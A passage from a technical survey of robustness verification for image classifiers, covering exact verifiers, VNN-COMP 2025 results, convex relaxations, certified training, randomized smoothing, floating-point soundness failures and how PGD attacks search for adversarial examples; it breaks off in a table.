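The residual network has 22 times as many ReLUs as the MNIST networks in the earlier comparison, yet the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The network's accuracy is only 27%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes and about 95% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training. Both networks in the table had certified training, which makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy. The solving time is short partly because the residual network misclassifies 73% of the unaltered images, and those need no proof.

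Whether exact verification works on a CIFAR-10 network depends partly on the network's training and accuracy. It works on some networks that are small or easy to verify, but it has not yet worked on the accurate ones at the usual $\varepsilon$ of 8/255.

### Unstable ReLUs and network size

The CIFAR-10 residual network was quick to verify despite its size, partly because fewer than 2% of its ReLUs are unstable. This fits the earlier comparison of two MNIST networks with the same architecture, where the one with more unstable ReLUs took far longer to verify.

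It is even possible to make a network harder to verify without changing any of its outputs. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3 in the perturbation ball. The unit is stable and outputs $z$. But the expression

$$2 + \max(0, z - 2) - \max(0, 2 - z)$$

also equals $z$, and it uses two unstable ReLUs. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites networks on this principle, turning stable units into unstable ones. Its developers contributed a set of original and rewritten networks to the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual verification competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning verifier solved 171 of the 220 problems in the set, and the verifier in third place solved 77. Rewriting leaves a network's robust accuracy exactly as it was, so any added difficulty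 comes from the way the network computes its function.

Setting a network's smallest weights to zero can make it much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues tried this on the MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, on which their verifier had been slowest. They zeroed the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's, and rescaled the rest. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points. The share of images on which the solver ran out of time fell from 16.5% to 3.2%, and the mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds.

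### Why the number of unstable ReLUs grows

For a unit in the first layer, the condition for instability is simple. Let its input at the original image be $z_0$ and its weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$. Over an $\ell_\infty$ ball, and ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, the unit's input runs from $z_0 - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$ to $z_0 + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. The unit is therefore unstable when

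$$|z_0| < \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A larger $\varepsilon$ widens this range. For example, a convolutional unit whose input is a 4×4 patch of pixels in three colours has 48 weights. If each weight has size 0.1, the unit is unstable at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ when $z_0$ lies within 0.04 of zero, and at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ when it lies within 0.15. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable ReLUs rose with $\varepsilon$ on all three MNIST networks they examined. In a network with certified training for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the number rose sharply just beyond $\varepsilon = 0.102$.

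Certified training for a larger $\varepsilon$ can limit the number of unstable ReLUs, but it lowers clean accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues tested four versions of the small MNIST network, with certified training for $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, each at the $\varepsilon$ it was trained for. The mean number of unstable ReLUs was 121, 116, 151 and 173, respectively. Clean accuracy fell from 98.1% for the first version to 73.9% for the last.

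A larger image gives a convolutional first layer more units but doesn't change the range of each one, because the layer applies the same small filters at every position. The small CIFAR-10 network has 6,244 ReLUs. The same layers applied to a 224×224 ImageNet photograph would have 301,156, of which about 17,900 would be unstable if the proportion stayed at 5.9%. In a fully connected first layer, a larger image adds terms to each sum, but the number of units stays the same. Positive and negative terms partly cancel in $z_0$, while $\sum_i |w_i|$ adds the absolute values of all the weights, so the range tends to grow faster than $z_0$.

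Depth makes the bounds looser. Under interval arithmetic, if the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights sum to 3, each layer can triple the width of the ranges, so five layers can make them 243 times as wide as the original perturbation. The true ranges are usually much narrower because changes in different units cancel. Methods that track how units depend on one another recover part of the difference, but they still lose some precision at each unstable ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues measured the looseness on MNIST networks with two and three hidden layers of 20 units each, which were small enough to compute the true smallest adversarial distance. The largest $\ell_\infty$ radius that the fast, incomplete methods could certify was less than half that distance, and the gap was wider for the deeper network.

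Adversarial training leaves more unstable ReLUs than certified training because its loss doesn't depend on the bounds $l$ and $u$. PGD finds one damaging point in the ball, and adversarial training lowers the network's error there. Certified training minimises an upper limit on the worst error in the ball. A verifier computes that limit from bounds like these, so narrower ranges lower the training loss. The comparison of the two MNIST networks may understate the difference, since Tjeng and colleagues trained the adversarial one with an extra penalty on the absolute size of its weights.

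Adversarially trained networks tend to take more computation to verify than ordinary ones, according to Bosman, Berger and colleagues in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. One likely reason is that a quick search finds an adversarial example for most images on an ordinary network, whereas verifying a robust image requires a proof that none exists. Bosman and colleagues tried to find the smallest adversarial distance for many images on several convolutional networks, but on CIFAR-10 exact verification took too much computation to give dependable results.

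### The 2025 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the most recent of these editions, held in Lisbon. In the 2025 edition, the organisers ran seven verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid adversarial example earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

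The winner was alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier from a team led from the University of Illinois. It uses branch and bound, but for large networks it replaces the linear program at each step with a faster calculation. This calculation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and combines the lines through the layers into a single linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. A short formula gives the minimum of a linear function over an $\ell_\infty$ ball, so a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once.

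The table gives its results on the four benchmarks most relevant here. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64 images. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. A vision transformer is an image classifier that divides the picture into patches and relates them through a mechanism called attention.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Unresolved |
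|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet, one ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Each problem in the first three rows had a time limit of 100 seconds. The competition capped each benchmark at six hours, so the average limit for the VGG16 problems was at most 20 minutes.

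None of these shares is a robust accuracy, because the organisers of each benchmark selected the images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed images that a basic version of its method could prove robust without splitting, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of test images. But the team had also used that basic method to train the CIFAR-100 networks, so they are easier to verify than adversarially trained networks of the same size.

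The two vision transformers are tiny, with two and three layers, and were trained mainly with adversarial training. Their clean accuracies are 59.78% and 62.21%. The benchmark uses $\varepsilon = 1/255$, one eighth of the larger value commonly used for CIFAR-10, 8/255. It excludes images that were easy to verify and those on which PGD found an adversarial example using 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each. Alpha-beta-CROWN left 75 of the 200 images in this filtered set unresolved. Attention also involves smooth curved functions. Splitting the range of such a function makes a linear approximation tighter but never exact, so branch and bound is no longer guaranteed to finish after finitely many splits, as it is on a ReLU network.

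High scores in the competition also need to be read with care. On CIFAR-100, a verifier called NNV reported 190 of the 200 images robust, while alpha-beta-CROWN returned adversarial examples for 29, so at least 19 images received both answers. NNV includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, because rounding errors can make the same adversarial example succeed on one machine and fail on another. NNV came first on this benchmark under the strict rule, but it received 19 penalties and came last when the organisers allowed a numerical tolerance of one millionth.

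### Clip-and-Verify

Part of alpha-beta-CROWN's recent progress comes from tighter bounds during branch and bound. On a large network, the search usually computes the bounds on hidden units once, before the first split, and reuses them. Each split adds information that could tighten these bounds, but recomputing them all is slow. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable ReLUs, for which recomputing the bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

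Their method converts each split into a constraint on the pixels. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and the verifier has required a ReLU with input $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ to be on. Only inputs with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ remain. Another ReLU has input $x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5$, which runs from −3.5 to 2.5 over the original square, so that ReLU is unstable there.

The faster version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the square to the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs. Here both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, so the second ReLU's input ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, which is a better bound but leaves the ReLU unstable. Complete clipping uses the constraint itself to compute the bound. The lowest value of $x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5$ among the remaining inputs is 0.5, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the ReLU is on throughout the subproblem and needs no split.

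Finding that minimum is a linear program, but with one constraint it reduces to a search over a single number. For a box with centre $\hat{x}$ and half-widths $\epsilon_j$, the minimum of $a \cdot x + c$ subject to $g \cdot x + h \le 0$ is

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0} \Big[ (a + \beta g) \cdot \hat{x} - \sum_j |a_j + \beta g_j|\,\epsilon_j + c + \beta h \Big]$$

In the example, the expression in brackets becomes $-|1 - \beta| - |2 - \beta| - 0.5 + \beta$. Its graph is made of straight pieces with corners at $\beta = 1$, where it equals −0.5, and $\beta = 2$, where it equals 0.5. It falls after the second corner, so the maximum is 0.5, as before. In general, the program only has to sort the corners and find the best one. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for this procedure, against 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming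 solver that they stopped after ten iterations. The two gave bounds of similar accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues compared verifiers on their own hardware, using the 2024 versions of the competition benchmarks and some older networks. Their baselines were beta-CROWN, an earlier form of the same search, and BICCOS, which adds constraints that it infers during branch and bound. The Clip-and-Verify column in the table shows the method combined with BICCOS, or with beta-CROWN for the vision transformers. The last column is an upper bound on the share that any verifier could prove.

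| Benchmark | beta-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 59.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 67.5% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 59.0% | not tested | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, adversarial training | 45.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, adversarial training | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |

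The gains on images are modest. The paper's headline figure, a 96% reduction in subproblems, comes from a control-system benchmark with only a few inputs, where the verifier splits the input range directly.

The last two rows are the most relevant to the MNIST saying, because these CIFAR-10 networks were trained adversarially. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the bracket for CNN-A is only 1.5 percentage points wide, so a nearly exact answer does not always require certified training. The bracket for CNN-B is 13.5 points wide, and Clip-and-Verify narrowed it by only half a point compared with BICCOS.

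### What "verifying an ImageNet network" means

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 benchmark problems for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and full-size input. But a problem in this benchmark can be much narrower than a robustness test over a whole perturbation ball. Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, selected pixels at random and let only those change. The number of changeable values ranges from one to all 150,528, and the benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the permitted change.

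When only one value can change, the perturbed images form a line segment. A verifier can follow the network along the segment from one linear piece to the next, however many parameters the network has. The proof covers only that value in that image, so it gives no guarantee if a different pixel changes or if two change together. To measure a robust accuracy comparable with the usual ImageNet scores, a verifier would have to let all 150,528 values change by up to 4/255 on thousands of images. Results on eighteen problems of mixed difficulty don't provide an estimate of that accuracy.

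Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty on other benchmarks in the competition. Three verifiers solved all 21 problems on image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, where only five input values could vary. The vision transformers are hundreds of times smaller, but all 3,072 of their input values could vary, and no verifier solved more than 62.5% of those problems.

The networks with the highest accuracy under attack are hard to verify for several reasons at once. They are evaluated against attacks that can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10 or $4/255$ on ImageNet, and their robustness comes from adversarial training. They are also much larger than the CIFAR-100 ResNets, the larger of which has 3.8 million parameters and a layout similar to a standard ResNet-18. Bosman and colleagues conclude that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art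 networks.

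## Proofs from looser bounds and from smoothing

An incomplete verifier is faster than an exact one, and any proof it finds is just as valid. But on adversarially trained networks, such proofs cover very few of the robust images, so attack-based scores are still important. Tighter bounds have helped only a little. Most progress has come from changing the classifier, either by training it to be easier to verify or by averaging its output over random noise added to the input.

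### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the interval arithmetic of the earlier worked network to a whole layer at once. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the inputs to a layer by a vector of midpoints $\mu$ and a vector of half-widths $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns them into

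$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each new interval gives the input to the next layer. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

The formula for $r'$ only adds, so it doesn't account for changes that cancel. For example, a layer might replace two numbers $a$ and $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Applying it twice gives back $a$ and $b$, so ten such layers do too. If each input can vary by at most $\varepsilon$, so can each output. But IBP multiplies the half-widths by $\sqrt2$ at every layer, which gives $32\varepsilon$ after ten layers. This example has no ReLUs, so the whole error comes from repeating the interval calculation.

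Linear relaxation, which alpha-beta-CROWN uses to bound its subproblems, avoids this error by keeping track of coefficients. It works backwards from the margin and replaces each unstable ReLU with a line below it if the unit's coefficient is positive, or a line above it if negative. In the ten-layer example, the coefficients cancel and the bound is exact.

In a real network the error enters at the unstable ReLUs. If a unit's input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $z = 0$, where the gap is

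$$\frac{-l\,u}{u - l}$$

This gap grows in proportion to the width of the range. Gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so errors still build up with depth, though usually more slowly than under IBP.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many relaxations of this kind, each somewhat tighter or faster than the last. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how tight such relaxations can get. The triangle described earlier is the tightest convex region around a single ReLU, so a verifier that uses it for every unit, with the tightest $l$ and $u$ that such relaxations can supply, reaches the limit for methods that relax each ReLU separately. Salman and colleagues proved that this limit also applies to methods that solve the dual problem, which replaces the constraints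 with multipliers.

Computing the limit takes two linear programs for every hidden unit, one for $l$ and one for $u$. The verifier has to solve them layer by layer, because each layer's triangles depend on the bounds from earlier layers. Salman and colleagues ran these programs on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, and their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time.

The table shows their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, converted from error rates to accuracies. The exact verifier had an hour per image, and the table gives a range where it ran out of time on some images. "Fast relaxation" is an earlier method that chooses its lines by a simple rule.

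| Training | ε | After PGD | Exact verifier | Best relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% to 79.57% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 95.83% | 94.22% to 95.82% | 89.96% | 86.60% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% to 83.75% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 42.71% | 40.15% | 39.83% | 33.15% |

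The adversarially trained network has only 200 ReLUs, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the fast relaxation's figure is 55 percentage points below PGD's, and the best relaxation narrows that gap by only 10 points. The exact verifier proved at least 65.63% of the images robust, which is at least 27 percentage points more than the best relaxation proved.

The network in the last row had certified training for $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Here, by contrast, the best relaxation is within 0.32 points of the true robust accuracy, while PGD's figure is 2.56 points too high. So a relaxation can be more accurate than an attack, but mainly on networks trained with a similar relaxation.

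A second experiment measured distances instead of accuracies. For ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues compared the largest radius that a relaxation could certify with the distance at which PGD found an adversarial example. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the two. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the PGD distance was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times larger for all the networks.

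The barrier applies to methods that relax one ReLU at a time. Branch and bound overcomes it by splitting the problem into subproblems. Semidefinite relaxations overcome it by constraining products of pairs of variables, but they need far more computation. *Cascading Robustness Verification* gives an example on a small MNIST network whose robust accuracy is at most 48% under attack. A semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes, partly because it failed to converge on some of them. Running a linear method first and the semidefinite one only on the remaining images certified 36% in 72 minutes, leaving 12% neither certified nor successfully attacked.

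### Certified training

IBP is too loose to prove much about most networks, but training can make its bounds tight. Gowal and colleagues compute worst-case logits, using the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. They train on a mixture of the loss on these logits and the ordinary loss. They start with $\varepsilon = 0$ and raise it slowly, because training is otherwise unstable. In 2018 this method raised the best verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ from 21.78% to 32.04%.

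Surprisingly, training with IBP works better than training with tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites earlier work that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the loss function less continuous and harder to minimise. However, IBP lowers accuracy. Since $r' = |W|r$, a network can keep its intervals narrow only by keeping the absolute values of its weights small, which penalises any function that relies on large terms cancelling.

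Newer methods reduce this penalty by mixing in adversarial training. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, tested several mixtures, of which the simplest is

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss at an adversarial example and $L_{\text{IBP}}$ the loss on the worst-case logits. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the best balance was near $\alpha = 0.5$. At $2/255$ it was below 0.01, so the IBP term needed very little weight. The mixed loss is no longer an upper limit on the worst error in the ball, so a low training loss proves nothing by itself. The proofs come afterwards, from branch and bound.

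The best recent results come from training with a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents AD-CERT, which trains the new network to give an adversarial example the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image. A related method, CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), matches the teacher's internal features instead. The table compares both methods with their teachers. "Attack" is accuracy under AutoAttack, and ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels.

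| Benchmark | Method | Teacher: clean | Teacher: attack | Clean | Attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 40.30% | 25.34% | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

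The certified networks have narrow bounds on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, the bounds are 35.84% and 36.69%, so AutoAttack can overstate robust accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points. In exchange, the networks lose about 20 points of clean accuracy compared with the teacher.

The proofs give almost no information about how robust the teachers are. On the first ten test images of each benchmark, the verifier behind the AD-CERT figures proved none of the teachers' predictions robust within 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma tried 500 images with his own teachers and proved 1.2% of predictions robust on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, 0.0% at $8/255$, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. The AD-CERT teacher at $8/255$ may not be more robust than its student, even though it scores 5.3 points higher under attack, because its true robust accuracy could be well below 41.99%.

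Small differences between certified training methods should be interpreted cautiously. AD-CERT's verified accuracy at $8/255$ is 0.32 points above the previous best for ReLU networks, but the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist's average over six runs at the same setting is ±0.50 points. De Palma and colleagues also followed what they call the "seemingly standard practice" of choosing training settings on the evaluation images, which tends to inflate results slightly.

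Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods at a single setting, because every method can trade clean accuracy for verified accuracy. They searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs and often found better settings than the published ones. They concluded that recent progress is smaller than it looks, especially at larger $\varepsilon$. The AD-CERT comparison fits this conclusion. At $8/255$, carefully tuned plain IBP reaches a verified accuracy of 35.28%, 0.56 points below AD-CERT, although its clean accuracy is 5 points lower. At $2/255$, AD-CERT's gain over plain IBP is large, at 9 points.

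### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another way to stop errors from growing with depth is to limit how much each layer can amplify changes in its input. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz, however long it is. If every logit is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ distance, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the true class's logit and raise another logit, each by at most $\varepsilon$. The image is therefore robust whenever its margin exceeds $2\varepsilon$, and checking this takes a single run of the network.

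SortNet, the best $\ell_\infty$ network of this type in these comparisons, has a verified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84% on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$. Both are higher than AD-CERT's, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this $\varepsilon$. At $2/255$ SortNet is behind, with 56.94% verified, and on TinyImageNet it reaches only 18.18%. Lipschitz limits are most effective for the $\ell_2$ distance, where designers can use orthogonal layers, which preserve distances exactly, as in the block reflector networks mentioned earlier.

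These networks have certificates because of how they are built. For an existing adversarially trained network, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound on the whole network's constant, but this bound is usually far too large to prove anything.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size because it never looks inside them. Let $F$ be an ordinary classifier, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $G$ adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the class that $F$ chooses most often:

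$$G(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[F(x + \eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $F$ returns class A with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $G$ returns A for every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, proved this radius and showed that it is tight, meaning that no larger one holds for every base classifier with the same probabilities.

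The two-class case shows where the formula comes from. Moving the image by a distance $t$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and some of them may cross into the region where $F$ answers B. Among all classifiers with the same $p_A$, the one that loses the most copies has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. For it, the probability of A falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - t/\sigma\big)$$

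which stays above one half as long as $t < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This equals $R$ when $p_B = 1 - p_A$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a probability of 0.8 certifies a radius of 0.42, and a probability of 0.99 certifies 1.16.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard procedure, which uses a first batch of noisy copies to identify the likely most common class and a second, separate batch of $n$ copies to compute a lower bound on $p_A$. This bound is correct with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the allowed chance of error. Even if the network assigns all $n$ copies to that class, the bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the largest possible radius is about $2.5\sigma$ for 1,000 copies and $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000.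 On 10,000 test images, this $\alpha$ allows up to about ten false certificates on average.

Smoothing works on full-size ImageNet networks. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports a smoothed ResNet-50 with a certified accuracy of 56% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 127/255, about 0.5. The previous best was 49%, and the improvement came from adding adversarial training.

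The certificate applies only to $G$, so $F$ may still have adversarial examples nearby. A network like the ordinary ResNet-18 described earlier, which was accurate under noise but not under attack, can have a high $p_A$ without being robust itself. Smoothing therefore can't check the scores of the networks on an attack-based leaderboard, because it replaces each network with a different classifier that must run the network many times for every prediction.

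The certified radius is also an $\ell_2$ distance, while most of those scores are for $\ell_\infty$ balls. The corners of an $\ell_\infty$ ball of size $\varepsilon$ are at an $\ell_2$ distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from its centre. To cover the usual ImageNet ball of $4/255$, a smoothed classifier would need a radius of 6.1, twelve times the radius of 0.5 at which the ResNet-50 reached 56%. A radius of 0.5 covers an $\ell_\infty$ ball of only about $0.33/255$, less than one step of an 8-bit colour value.

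### Rounding errors in proofs

Most proofs describe a network that computes with exact real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, computing $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1.

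Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to find adversarial examples for images that MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, had declared robust. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then took the point in the ball with the smallest margin and changed its pixels at random by up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$, looking for a point that the running network mislabeled. They tried 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same convolution, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

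This doesn't mean that a quarter of all such proofs are wrong, because the search needed images at the very edge of robustness, and few unaltered test images have a smallest margin of around one millionth. An incomplete verifier, CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened versions, so its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. That protection fails if an opponent also chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard built a small network that CROWN certified as robust and found adversarial examples for it on all five implementations.

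Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and hid a backdoor in an MNIST network, triggered by the machine instead of the image. They added a unit that computes a sum like the one above. Its result depends on the number format or the order of addition, and one of the possible results makes the network give wrong answers. In one version, with the same graphics processor and software, the network's accuracy was 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one.

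They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. All ten configurations detected that version of the backdoor but missed one triggered by the number format. They also missed the hardest version based on the order of addition, although none of the eight software and hardware set-ups that Szász and colleagues tried triggered it. The verifiers' results were correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic, or with one way of rounding, but the deployed program computed something else. Some false proofs instead come from programming errors in the verifier, and a benchmark called SoundnessBench has exposed several of these.

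Rounding probably changes the verified accuracy of an honestly trained network very little. It matters more when someone uses a proof to decide whether to trust a network from an unknown source. Verifying a slightly larger ball adds some safety but doesn't guarantee it, because an opponent can scale the network to magnify its rounding errors. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier will have to assume a deterministic machine and reproduce its order of operations. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding all weights and intermediate values to coarse steps, so that the verifier and the network compute identical numbers, but there is much less research on training and verifying such networks.

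## How PGD searches for an adversarial example and why it can miss

Proofs cover very few of the images on which an accurate, adversarially trained network is robust, so its published robustness score comes from attacks, most of which are versions of PGD. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the usual way to test robustness and to generate examples for adversarial training.

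### The update rule

The attack starts at a random point $x^0$ in the ball around the image $x$ and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^t))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse, and is usually the same cross-entropy loss used to train the network. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases. The sign function reduces each rate to +1, −1 or 0, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest point in the ball. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, this means clipping each value to the range from $\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ to $\min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$. For example, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a colour value that was originally 120 can rise to at most 128. If it has reached 127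 and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection brings it back to 128.

The sign step comes from treating the loss as linear near the current point. If each input value may change by at most $\alpha$, a linear function rises most when every value moves by the full $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. For $\ell_2$ balls, PGD usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

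A complete attack on one image works as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball.
2. Run the network on the current point. If the label is wrong, stop and return the point as an adversarial example.
3. Otherwise compute the gradient, take a step, project, and go back to 2, up to a fixed number of steps.
4. If the run fails, start again from a new random point, up to a fixed number of restarts. If every run fails, count the image as surviving.

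An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, all at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

### Cost on ImageNet

Each PGD step needs one forward pass to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The backward pass gives the derivatives for all colour values at once and takes a few times as long as the forward pass. Estimating the same gradient by changing one colour value at a time would take 150,529 forward passes for an ImageNet photograph. Unstable ReLUs don't affect how long a step takes, but each one can double an exact verifier's work.

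Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet test images at 1,000 steps each takes a lot of computation, but a laboratory can do it. The attack would take up to 50 million steps, and training processes about that many images in 40 passes through the 1.2 million training images. Doldo and colleagues counted 29.1 million steps for one large network, ConvNeXt-L, whose accuracy under attack was 58.15%. Almost all of those steps were on images that survived the attack, because the median successful attack took only three steps.

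### A small network on which PGD fails

The one-input network that illustrated exact verification also shows how PGD can miss. With a constant of 0.45, its margin on the ball from −1 to 1 is

$$f(x) = 0.45 - \max(0, x) + \max(0, 2x - 1)$$

| Range of x | Margin | Slope | Direction of a PGD step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.45 | 0 | none |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.45 − x | −1 | right |
| 0.5 to 1 | x − 0.55 | +1 | left |

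The margin is negative only between 0.45 and 0.55, so adversarial examples occupy 5% of the ball. The loss is $-f$, so PGD lowers the margin.

A run that starts below 0 has a zero gradient, so it never moves. A run that starts at the original input, $x = 0$, also stays put, because common software sets a ReLU's derivative at zero to zero.

A run that starts at 0.2 has a useful gradient, but the result depends on the step size. With a step of 0.2, it moves to 0.4 and then to 0.6, and the margin is 0.05 at both points. The gradient at 0.6 sends it back to 0.4, so the run alternates between the two points forever. With a step of 0.1, it moves through 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, where the margin is −0.05, and succeeds.

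The table gives the share of uniformly random starts that succeed.

| Step size | Steps allowed | Successful starts |
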